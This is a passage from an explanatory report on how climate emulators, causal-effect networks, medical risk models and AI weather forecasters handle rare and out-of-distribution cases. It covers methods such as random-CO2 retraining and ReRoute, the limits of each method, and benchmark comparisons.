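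Their networks, which also had energy conservation built in, trained only on undisturbed data from two idealised models of atmospheric turbulence, yet predicted the responses to both weak and strong pushes. For the real tropical climate, where the record is short and many variables are missing, a first model got only the broad pattern right. Adding memory of past conditions improved it considerably. Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, had found a similar contrast in a simple system. A network learned the right responses when the data included every variable, but when some were hidden, the result depended on which variables the researcher chose to model and how the model represented the missing ones.

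### Carbon dioxide as a stand-in for a warm ocean

The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a clear example of a narrow model that fails to separate the effects of two inputs. An emulator is a model trained to imitate a physical system or a simulator, using a fraction of the simulator's computation. ACE predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current atmosphere, sea surface temperature, sea ice and CO₂ concentration. It repeats this step on its own output to simulate years or decades.

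Sea surface temperature and CO₂ rose together in the data the developers used to train ACE. At a given sea surface temperature, CO₂ has little immediate effect on the air near the ground. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* that a large increase in CO₂ changes the heating of the lower atmosphere by only about 0.1°C per day, far less than ordinary weather does. But a network that attributes much of the surface warming to CO₂ fits the historical data just as well.

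Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, separated the two inputs and compared earlier versions of ACE with SHiELD, the physics-based simulator that had produced their training data:

- **CO₂ held at its 1979 level while the sea warmed as it did historically.** The surface air should have warmed nearly as much as before. ACE's global average rose by only about 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020, noticeably less than SHiELD's.
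- **Sea surface 4°C warmer, CO₂ unchanged.** ACE predicted slight warming over the oceans and cooling over land.
- **CO₂ suddenly quadrupled while the sea was still cool.** A version of ACE trained on stable climates with one, two and four times the normal CO₂ moved almost at once to the stable climate for four times. Its lower atmosphere got there in about 90 days, although the ocean should have delayed most of the warming for years. Rainfall initially fell about ten times as much as it should have.

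When CO₂ stayed at its 1979 level, and when it quadrupled, neither the starting CO₂ level nor the starting sea surface temperatures were new to the model, but their combination was. Standard tests didn't reveal the problem because the two inputs were correlated in the test data too.

Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on a simulated pre-industrial climate and tested it with the Earth's orbit of 6,000 years ago. Almost all temperatures and salinities in the test were within the training range, but their seasonal and geographical patterns were different. The emulator reproduced the main pattern of change near the surface but underestimated its size. As training continued, improvement on the usual error measures didn't guarantee improvement on this test.

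### Retraining on simulations with random CO₂

Clark and colleagues remedied this by creating the missing combinations. They ran nine five-year SHiELD simulations in which the sea surface warmed by 1°C per year while CO₂ jumped to a new level every 30 days. Each level was a central value multiplied by 2ⁿ, with n drawn at random between −2 and 2. The central value was one, two or four times the 1997 concentration, so CO₂ could be anywhere from a quarter to 16 times the 1997 level, whatever the sea temperature.

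They then trained a new version of ACE on 90 simulated years, 30 of which came from these runs. A control version had the same design and number of training years, but no random CO₂. Only the version trained with random CO₂ responded accurately to every change. With the sea 4°C warmer, its pattern of surface warming typically differed from SHiELD's by 0.22°C. After CO₂ quadrupled, temperatures throughout the atmosphere changed at about the right speed.

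The control version did reasonably well near the surface when CO₂ stayed at its 1979 level. But when CO₂ suddenly quadrupled, it still hadn't reached the right climate ten years later. Forcing it to conserve energy helped a little, since the physically impossible jump to a warmer climate had violated energy conservation. It didn't fix the problem, because many wrong responses also conserve energy. The model trained with random CO₂ roughly conserved energy without being forced to.

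Mixing in the new runs didn't noticeably harm performance under familiar conditions, and the new model needed about 25% less training data than either earlier version. But in one of four 1,000-year runs, the upper atmosphere suddenly dried out in year 506 and the surface then warmed by 1.6°C. Clark and colleagues' tests suggest that the random-CO₂ data were not the main cause.

This remedy requires a simulator, and the emulator inherits the simulator's errors. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that success on held-out simulations shows that an emulator matches the simulator, but not necessarily the Earth. There is only one historical record, and nobody can rerun history with random CO₂ levels.

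### Supplying the known part of the mechanism

Physicists know fairly precisely how CO₂ absorbs and emits radiation, even though they can't calculate every later effect on clouds and rain. Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, use this knowledge in a method called ReRoute:

f(x, s, z) = G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s)

- x is the current state of the atmosphere.
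- s is the actual CO₂ concentration, and s₀ is a fixed reference value (363 parts per million in the main experiments).
- z is the remaining inputs, such as sea surface temperature and sea ice.
- G is the pretrained emulator, which now always receives s₀ in place of the actual CO₂ concentration.
- Γ is the immediate effect of changing CO₂ from s₀ to s, which is zero when s = s₀.

Yao and colleagues compute Γ in advance with a standard radiation program. They hold an average atmosphere fixed, change only the CO₂, and record how much each layer heats or cools. The effect grows with the logarithm of the concentration, so quadrupling CO₂ has twice the effect of doubling it. They then fine-tune G on its original training data, with Γ added to its output.

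Because G always receives the same CO₂ value, it can't use CO₂ as a proxy for a warm ocean. It has to predict any warming that Γ doesn't account for from the state of the atmosphere and the remaining inputs, chiefly the sea surface temperature. To simulate another concentration, the user changes s in Γ and leaves G unchanged. Γ supplies only the initial change in each six-hour step. The next step starts from the altered atmosphere, so G computes the later effects on winds, moisture and rain.

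Yao and colleagues applied ReRoute to the control version of Clark and colleagues' model, which was trained without random-CO₂ data. The table gives the average error across 51 output variables, in standardised units.

| Test | Control version | With ReRoute | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical conditions, 2012–2020 | 0.0359 | 0.0327 | −9% |
| CO₂ fixed at its 1979 level | 0.0311 | 0.0330 | +6% |
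| CO₂ suddenly quadrupled | 0.1619 | 0.1324 | −18.2% |
| CO₂ varied at random | 0.1135 | 0.0775 | −31.8% |

ReRoute helped most in the two severe tests and made little difference in the mild ones. However, its error after a sudden quadrupling of CO₂ was still four times its error under historical conditions. The comparison doesn't show how close ReRoute comes to the version that Clark and colleagues trained with random CO₂, because they don't report the same error measure for that version. Their graphs do show it following SHiELD closely after a quadrupling.

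ReRoute's main advantage is that it works without a simulator of the whole climate. Yao and colleagues also applied it to a version of ACE trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the Earth's actual weather since 1940. With CO₂ fixed at its 1940 level and the sea warming as observed, the original emulator lost much of the historical warming, especially over land and near the poles. The emulator with ReRoute kept most of that warming. No correct answer exists for comparison, so this is evidence that the response is more physically sensible, but it doesn't measure accuracy. In a separate check with a known answer, covering ten held-out years, ReRoute lowered the emulator's count of tropical cyclones from 49.8 to 43.6 per year, closer to the 40.3 in ERA5.

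The improvement was larger in a simulation of a fluid that carries and spreads a substance. The flow speed and the rate of spreading had a correlation of 0.989 in training, and the researchers then varied them independently. ReRoute reduced the error by 89.6% after 100 steps. But Γ was the exact effect of changing both inputs, calculated from the known equation at every step, so the network only had to learn what happens at one fixed setting. This shows that the method works when Γ is exact, which is rarely the case.

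### What the ReRoute guarantee assumes

Yao and colleagues prove that ordinary data and a known Γ can together determine the effect of setting s to a new value. They checked the core of the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proof relies on four assumptions, each of which could fail in practice.

Γ has to include every direct effect of s. For example, if CO₂ also changed how much water plants release into the air but Γ covered only radiation, G could not represent the missing effect because it never receives the actual CO₂ value.

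The direct effect also has to be the same under all other conditions. For CO₂ this is only approximately true, because its effect on heating depends on temperature and moisture. Mahesh and colleagues avoid this approximation in a different hybrid by running the radiation program on the current atmosphere at every step, which takes more computing.

This approach assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both s and the outcome, which may well be false for historical data. Methane and aerosols changed over the same decades as CO₂, and ACE doesn't receive them as inputs, so G could still attribute some of their effects to sea surface temperature.

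Finally, the responses in the data have to determine the response to the new value of Γ. If that value lies within the observed range, the response only has to change smoothly with Γ. Beyond that range, the model has to extrapolate, and the data can't test whether the extrapolation holds. At 16 times the usual CO₂, Γ gives the size of the initial push, but G still has to predict how the atmosphere will react to a push it has never had.

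Mahesh and colleagues found that giving a network the correct heating doesn't guarantee a correct response. They used a version of ACE that doesn't take CO₂ as an input, trained on simulations with constant greenhouse gases. When the radiation program supplied the heating from extra CO₂, the standard network predicted the wrong change in rainfall. Its training data contained much larger local temperature changes, but never a small one everywhere at once, and the network used information from the whole globe to predict rain in each place. After the researchers redesigned it to predict rain from the air in and around each location, it gave roughly the right global change in rainfall with the same training data. As with the orbit networks, the design helped determine which rule the network learned.

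These were month-long forecasts with fixed sea surface temperatures, so they test only the fast part of the climate's response. The redesign worked because rainfall depends mostly on local conditions. It might make predictions worse in a problem where distant influences matter more.

### Costs and coverage

| Source of causal information | What it costs | Edge cases it can help with | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
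| Several environments | Data from many sites that differ in the right ways, and often some accuracy in familiar conditions | Correlations that weaken or reverse far more than they did in training | Shortcuts that work at every training site |
| Interventions | Experiments or a good simulator, and usually retraining | Rare events and new combinations that somebody can create on purpose | Values and variables that nobody varied |
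| A known mechanism | Near-exact knowledge of how one input acts | New combinations involving that input, and sometimes values beyond its range | Every other input, and later effects that the model has to extrapolate |

For the climate emulator, fine-tuning with ReRoute took less than a day on two graphics processors. Yao and colleagues estimate that this was about one-eighteenth of the computing needed to train the version with random-CO₂ data, not counting the simulations themselves. The method is worthwhile if the radiation program already exists. It would be a poor choice for predicting pneumonia deaths, because nobody has an equation for the effect of intensive care and a randomised trial might be the only reliable way to measure it.

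Interventions are the most direct way to deal with rare events. A simulator can produce a thousand sudden jumps in CO₂ as easily as one, and a robot can practise with a slippery box until slipping is no longer rare in its training data. Comparing environments helps less, because an event that occurs once in 10,000 cases at each of five hospitals provides very few examples for a statistical test.

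Knowing which inputs to separate is often the hardest part. Climate scientists already knew what a warmer ocean should do, so they noticed that ACE relied too heavily on CO₂. Methane, other greenhouse gases and aerosols can all change independently of CO₂, and Clark and colleagues say the best way to build training data for them is still an open question. Ten inputs that can each be low, normal or high have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Random sampling can cover many of these without running them all, but only for inputs that somebody has thought to include.

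## Models built to estimate the effect of an action

A climate emulator estimates the effect of CO₂ as one part of a larger forecast. Other narrow models only estimate the effect of an action, such as how much a drug would improve a patient's chances or whether an e-mail would bring a customer to a website. They usually work from a table of past cases, with a row for each case and columns for its characteristics, the action taken and the outcome.

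### Two outcomes, only one of them recorded

Statisticians define effects in terms of potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome a patient would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome the same patient would have without it. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). No record ever contains both, so models estimate averages instead:

- The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], covers the whole population.
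- The conditional average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], covers only patients with characteristics x. This is the relevant one for edge cases, because a drug that helps people on average may harm a rare type of patient.

Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, a tutorial, set out the usual assumptions that make these averages estimable from observations:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who got the treatment have the same potential outcomes, on average, as those who didn't. The data can't confirm this.
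- **Overlap.** Every type of patient has some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it.
- **Stable treatments.** One patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome, and "treated" means the same thing for everyone. A vaccine that also protects the neighbours breaks this assumption.

If all three hold, then

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

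where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Everything on the right can come from records, so the effect is the difference between two ordinary predictions. Another method weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment that patient received. In the earlier hospital example, a treated mild case had a one-in-five chance of treatment and so counts five times, and the weighted recovery rates come to the same 70% and 60% as the adjustment formula. "Doubly robust" estimators combine the two methods and, given enough data, are accurate if either the outcome predictions or the treatment probabilities are right.

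### Training on simulated experiments

Analysts have traditionally chosen, tuned and trained an estimator for each new table. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, and Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, presented networks that skip these steps. Developers train such a network once, on simulated data:

1. They draw a causal model at random, including its graph, the functions that connect the variables, and the background noise.
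2. They run the model to produce a table of observations, in which the other variables influence who gets the treatment.
3. They replace the rule for the treatment with a constant and compute what happens to a new case with the treatment and without it.
4. They give the network the table and the new case's characteristics. The network outputs a probability distribution over the answer, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the true answer more probable.

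Do-PFN's developers repeated this with millions of causal models. They had to use simulations because a real table never contains the answer from step 3. The finished network's weights stay fixed during use, and it takes the whole new table as input and outputs its estimates in one pass. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) timed CausalPFN at about 0.03 seconds for a table of 672 cases on a data-centre graphics card.

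CausalPFN's assumptions are built into its simulated tables. The developers start with a real or synthetic table, such as one describing houses. They use some columns as characteristics and relabel two others as the expected outcomes with and without a treatment. A random formula then turns each row's characteristics into a probability of treatment, and the simulated record keeps only the outcome that matches the treatment. There is no unmeasured confounding because treatment depends only on the recorded characteristics and chance. Overlap always holds because the formula can't produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

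*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduces a third network, CausalFM. All three networks are tiny compared with language models.

| Network | Simulated family | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Random causal graphs, including some with hidden confounders | Distribution of the outcome if somebody sets the treatment | 7.3 million |
| CausalPFN | Tables with overlap and no hidden confounders | Distribution of the expected outcome with and without treatment | 20 million |
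| CausalFM | A separate family, and a separate network, for each of three causal settings | Distribution of the difference between the two outcomes | 2.7 million |

Balazadeh and colleagues study the ideal output for a family of simulated processes. They prove that, as the table grows, this output converges on the true expected outcomes for almost every process in the family if and only if observations determine those outcomes throughout the family. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the causal information comes from the simulations, which leave out every process in which a hidden confounder could explain the same records.

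### Benchmark results

Most benchmarks combine the characteristics of real people with simulated outcomes, so the true effects are known. Balazadeh and colleagues compared CausalPFN with 11 older methods on 310 such tasks. At estimating effects for each type of case, CausalPFN had an average rank of 2.30, and the next best method had 3.57. At estimating the average effect across all cases, its rank of 4.45 was slightly behind two older methods, at 4.31 and 4.41. But 300 of the 310 tasks are variations on three datasets. On the other ten, from a 2016 competition, five of the older methods had lower errors than CausalPFN.

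Stith and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CausalPFN, tested all three networks on data about a job-training programme. They used two versions of the data, each with a different comparison group and strong confounding. The table gives the error in the estimated average effect as a share of the true effect.

| Method | Error, version 1 | Error, version 2 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 s |
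| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 s |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 s |
| Separate predictors for treated and untreated | 28% | 4% | 1,803 s |
| Weighting by treatment probability | 15% | 8% | not given |

The older methods took a long time to run partly because the researchers allowed 900 seconds of tuning for each component. Do-PFN and CausalFM consistently missed nearly all of the effect, which Stith and colleagues interpret as a systematic shrinking of estimates towards zero. They report that *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) found that some of these networks inherit a bias from their simulated family, probably because the family contains too little confounding.

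Do-PFN had done much better in its developers' own tests on simulated tables from six kinds of causal graph, where it performed about as well as methods that received the true graph. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that its performance on real data depends critically on how well the simulated family captures real causal processes.

Marketing experiments test these models on real outcomes. Balazadeh and colleagues used the estimates to rank customers by how much a campaign would influence them. CausalPFN's average score was 0.952, against 0.944 for the best older method. Because the companies had chosen at random which customers to contact, the experiments test whether a model can find the people who respond, but not whether it can remove confounding. CausalPFN's scores dropped when the researchers used full tables of around a million rows instead of samples of 50,000.

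### When the real process is outside the simulated family

To test CausalPFN on data unlike its training data, Balazadeh and colleagues trained versions of it on processes built from either wave-like functions or polynomials, then tested each version on both families. On the family a version was trained on, its intervals contained the true effect at least as often as intended. On the other family, its intervals were severely overconfident, so a "95%" interval contained the true effect much less than 95% of the time.

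The researchers corrected this by adjusting the intervals until they fitted the outcomes in the observed table, and the overconfidence disappeared in their tests. The correction relies on a pattern that held in every case they tried, but they haven't proved it always holds. It also can't protect against a hidden confounder, because two processes that produce the same records but have different effects would get the same correction.

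Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, simulated each causal process once, with a confounder, and then gave the networks different columns from the same data. One version included the confounder. Others replaced it with noisy measurements of it, with an intermediate step that carries the treatment's whole effect, or with an instrument, a random factor that affects the outcome only by changing who gets treated. Each version contains enough information, in principle, to work out the same effect.

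No pretrained causal network was best on every version, partly because the developers hadn't trained every network for all of them. More worryingly, some estimates changed when the researchers altered the process but kept the true effects the same. Some networks also failed to follow real changes in the effects. TabPFN, an ordinary predictor for tables, was competitive with the causal networks and beat several of them once it was combined with the right textbook formula for each version.

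### Causal reasoning or a learned procedure

Robertson and colleagues trained a second network on Do-PFN's simulated family, but to predict ordinary outcomes instead of the results of interventions. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better, which is the best evidence that these networks learn something beyond ordinary prediction. The researchers think Do-PFN may first infer the causal structure from the table and then make the appropriate adjustment, but they leave checking this inside the network to future work.

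However, a good predictor can estimate effects without causal training if there is no unmeasured confounding. Balazadeh and colleagues found that TabPFN, used this way, had a lower error than CausalPFN on the competition tasks (0.54 against 0.92) but a higher error on the other three datasets. Training TabPFN further on CausalPFN's simulated tables lowered its error on all four datasets.

Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, used TabPFN and similar networks for the predictions inside doubly robust estimators. In their harder simulation, the recorded variables were distorted versions of the real confounders. The 95% confidence intervals based on these networks contained the true effect 90–91% of the time, averaged over three sample sizes, compared with 66% for the best conventional method. But in an easier simulation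 with only 200 patients, TabPFN's intervals contained the true effect just 66% of the time when it estimated treatment probabilities for the same patients it had been given as examples, apparently because it had memorised who was treated. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which makes each patient's prediction from other patients' data.

These networks seem closer to applying a learned statistical procedure than to reasoning causally about a particular case. The thousand hospital records from the start of the report supported opposite recommendations, depending on whether the groups were levels of severity or of blood pressure after treatment. CausalPFN's training tables contain only characteristics from before treatment, so it should estimate a benefit in both cases, which would be wrong when the groups are blood pressure levels. A statistician's formula has the same limitation, but the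 statistician can ask whether blood pressure was measured before or after treatment.

Some successors from 2026 let users supply such knowledge. *Use What You Know* (2026) presents a network that accepts partial information about which variables affect which others, and Stith and colleagues report that this improved its estimates considerably. They also describe networks that handle doses instead of a yes-or-no treatment, sequences of treatments over time, and cases where the data can only narrow an effect to a range.

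### When doctors never treated anyone of that type

A lack of overlap is the causal form of the edge-case problem. For example, a table of 10,000 patients might include 20 with a rare clotting disorder, whose doctors never gave them the drug being studied. Suppose half of these 20 recovered. Estimating the drug's effect on such patients also requires their recovery rate with the drug, but the table has no cases to average. That rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so even if the 50% rate without the drug is exact, the effect could be anything from −50 to +50 percentage points. More records wouldn't narrow that range if they came from doctors who also never gave such patients the drug.

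The problem would barely show in the average effect or in a benchmark that scores average effects. These patients are 0.2% of the total, so knowing nothing about them adds only 0.2 percentage points to the range of possible average effects.

A model will usually still return an estimate for these patients, based on how the drug affects other people. The estimate may be right, but the data can't support it without an assumption about how similar the two groups are. A well-calibrated network should at least give a wide interval. The width depends on how much effects vary between types of patient in the network's simulated family, which has nothing to do with clotting disorders.

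A few treated patients may not be enough for a reliable estimate. If doctors treat 1% of patients of some type, and the table has 200 patients of that type, the estimate will be based on about two treated people, each counted as 100 in a weighted average.

Weckstein and colleagues estimated average effects for only 35 of their 44 simulated processes, because the other nine lacked full overlap. For all 44, they could still estimate the average effect among patients who got the treatment. That requires only that every type of treated patient sometimes goes untreated, so the estimate excludes types that doctors never treat. It is a legitimate estimate of a different effect, but it doesn't help a doctor whose next patient has the clotting disorder.

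Doctors often have a firm rule for treating unusual patients, and the more strictly they follow it, the less can be learned from their records about what would happen if they didn't. Finding out requires a trial that includes such patients, or enough knowledge of how the drug works to justify applying the effect seen in other patients to them.

### An accurate risk score that harms patients

Many hospitals use models that, like the old pneumonia model, predict a patient's risk without estimating the effect of treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can harm patients even if its predictions are accurate, and that this harm can make the model appear more accurate.

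In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with the best prospects. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats exactly the wrong people. With invented numbers, and 100 patients of each type:

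| | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50% | 50 | 30 |
| Total | | 120 | 100 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The predictions match the old records perfectly, but acting on them leads to 20 more deaths. The AUC rises because the model ranks patients with slow-growing tumours above the others, and the gap between the two groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was working better.

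A useful model can also appear to get worse once it is in use. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. A hospital uses a risk model to identify the high-risk group and gives them a preventive drug, which cuts their heart attacks to 15. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the drug prevented 25 of the heart attacks the model predicted, so withdrawing the model for poor performance would be a mistake.

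A calibration check compares predicted rates with actual ones. At the cancer centre, it would reveal a change, because the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which 30% survive. It wouldn't show whether the change was good, since the heart model also becomes miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model with one yes-or-no input in a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. They prove that such a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it made no difference to outcomes, either because nobody's treatment changed or because it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect.

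Retraining on the new records would make matters worse at the cancer centre, because the model would learn to predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours and treating them would look even less worthwhile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a scarce therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model excludes stem-cell transplant patients because it predicts that fewer than 10% will survive, their survival may fall further, and nobody will notice if better ECMO technology would now save them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would weaken the loop, but the data would still lack patients who were treated.

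The underlying problem is again a lack of overlap. Before the cancer centre had the model, it gave radiotherapy to every patient with a fast-growing tumour, and afterwards to none. Neither set of records alone is enough to estimate the effect of radiotherapy on these patients. Comparing the two periods would show the fall in survival, but other changes between them may have contributed to it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend evaluating a model with a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would die in the group with the model and 40% in the group without it. A trial with about 385 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, not counting the extra patients needed because caregivers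 differ.

Rare types of patient are much harder to protect in this way. If only 1% of tumours were fast-growing, the overall death rates would differ by 0.2 percentage points, and the trial would need more than 800,000 patients in each group to detect the difference. Comparing only patients with fast-growing tumours would take about 90 in each group, but the researchers would have to enrol about 9,000 per group to find them.

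## How weather models forecast record-breaking events

Rare cases are far easier to study in weather than in medicine. A global forecast covers hundreds of thousands of places several times a day, so events that almost never happen in any one place still add up to a large sample. Observations show within days whether a forecast was right, and forecasting a storm doesn't alter it, so there is no feedback loop like the one at the cancer centre. In 2026, two research groups used such samples to test whether learned models can forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data for the same place. They reached opposite conclusions, partly because they tested different kinds of model.

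### Why a single forecast tends towards the average

A physics-based model calculates the weather by solving equations for the movement of air, heat and water. A learned forecaster isn't given these equations and learns from past weather instead. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. Engineers take about 40 years of reconstructed weather from a dataset such as ERA5 and pair the state of the global atmosphere at one moment with its state 6 to 24 hours later. The network learns to predict the later state from the earlier one. Like the climate emulator, it repeats this step to forecast further ahead.

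The best-known early AI weather models, GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai, each produce a single forecast. Developers often train such models to reduce squared error, which makes the best forecast the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a city's July record is 40°C, and Friday has a 60% chance of reaching 36°C and a 40% chance of reaching 42°C. The best single forecast is 38.4°C, a temperature that won't occur. Even a model that estimated the odds perfectly would forecast a record only if the chance of 42°C exceeded two-thirds.

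A probabilistic model produces an ensemble, which is a set of different forecasts for the same day. In the example, about 40% of them should show 42°C. Weather services also make ensembles with physics-based models, by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions.

### Physics ahead on the records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells and found each cell's most extreme values for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017, nearly all of the AI models' training period. Any 2020 value beyond those extremes counted as a record, so an unusually mild January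 day could be a heat record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

Even heat records made up fewer than one in 1,000 cases in the test year, so they barely affect a model's average error. Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest for forecasts a few days ahead, where it should matter most for warnings. The results for 2018 were similar.

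The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, as though each place had a soft limit near the most extreme value in its history. HRES showed this pattern much less, and its error for cold records hardly changed with the margin. The AI models also forecast too few records and tended to miss the same ones.

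Testing only on days when a record fell can be misleading, because a model that predicted a record every day would do well. Zhang and colleagues therefore also looked at the cases where GraphCast and HRES had both forecast a record, and they plotted how many false alarms each model gave for a given share of records correctly predicted. HRES did better on both checks. It also did better than the operational versions of two AI models when they compared all three against the same data. The effective sample is smaller than the number of records, though, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells.

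In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, who studies AI forecasting and wasn't involved in the study, said that the three AI models were from an older generation and that newer ones were probabilistic.

### AI ahead on the record heat of 2022

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of those newer models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against IFS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The test used heat records over land in 2022, again measured against 1979–2017. It also included a version of IFS with a simple statistical correction for each place, since weather services rarely publish raw output.

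One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). Another is the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, which therefore gave forecasters no warning of them. The last column of the table gives the number of records that occurred divided by the number the ensemble implied, so 1 is ideal.

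| | Improvement in Brier score over IFS, 72 hours ahead | Records hotter than every forecast | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

Many of the physics ensemble's misses occurred because its forecasts were too similar to one another. Correcting this reduced the misses to WeatherNext2's level, but the corrected ensemble then predicted too many records, so its Brier score improved less.

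Wessel and colleagues argue that Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible course of events, which may include the extreme. This averaging mutes the model's forecasts on record days, so muted forecasts don't show that the model lacks information about extremes.

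This explains why the AI forecasts looked muted, but it can't be the whole reason HRES beat them. In the city with a 40% chance of 42°C, the average forecast is 3.6°C too low on the days when 42°C occurs. A simulation that picked one of the two outcomes with the right odds would be exactly right on 40% of those days and 6°C too low on the rest, for a root-mean-square error of about 4.6°C. Such a simulation therefore does worse than the average forecast even on record days. HRES must either have used better information about the records or have been biased towards extremes.

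The evidence on that point conflicts. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the physics ensemble's average in more than 80% of record cases, which fits either explanation. Leaning towards extremes would cause false alarms, but HRES did well in Zhang and colleagues' test that counted them. However, Wessel and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which single AI forecasts carried more information about extremes than physics forecasts, after researchers statistically adjusted both.

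What counts as a record also depends on the dataset. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The main results use the operational analysis, on which developers had fine-tuned the AI models. When judged against ERA5, the same models did worse than IFS on the Brier score for records 72 hours ahead, but better at 84 hours. In 2020, by contrast, an AI model trained only on ERA5 beat IFS when judged against ERA5 and lost when judged against the operational analysis. Learned models evidently pick up the peculiarities of the dataset they train on.

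Weather stations are a more neutral check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was 10% better than IFS's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. But a grid cell tens of kilometres wide can't capture every local peak, and about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast from the AI models, compared with 62–63% for IFS.

For record heat, the best AI ensembles outperformed the physics ensemble in use in 2022, which has since gained a higher resolution. Record cold and wind haven't been tested in this way. Apart from the check on 2020, the evidence comes from a single year. The headline scores combine records broken by narrow and wide margins, so they don't show whether the probabilistic models' errors grow with the margin. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

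### Taking the strong cyclones out of the training data

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, points out that weather unprecedented at one location may have many precedents from other places in a global model's training data. Testing whether a model can forecast weather without precedent anywhere in its training data therefore requires controlling what those data contain.

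Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, took this approach. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers trained the AI model FourCastNet on several versions of ERA5, with five copies for each version:

- the full data from 1979 to 2015;
- the data without any moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
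- the data with the same number of moments removed at random, but with the strong cyclones kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only, or in the western Pacific only.

They then had the models forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressures fell below 970 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. The models trained on strong cyclones did fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Those trained without strong cyclones predicted that a storm would strengthen for about a day, until it neared the limit of their training data, and then almost stop strengthening. Their typical forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. If the storm was already stronger than any in their training data when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken.

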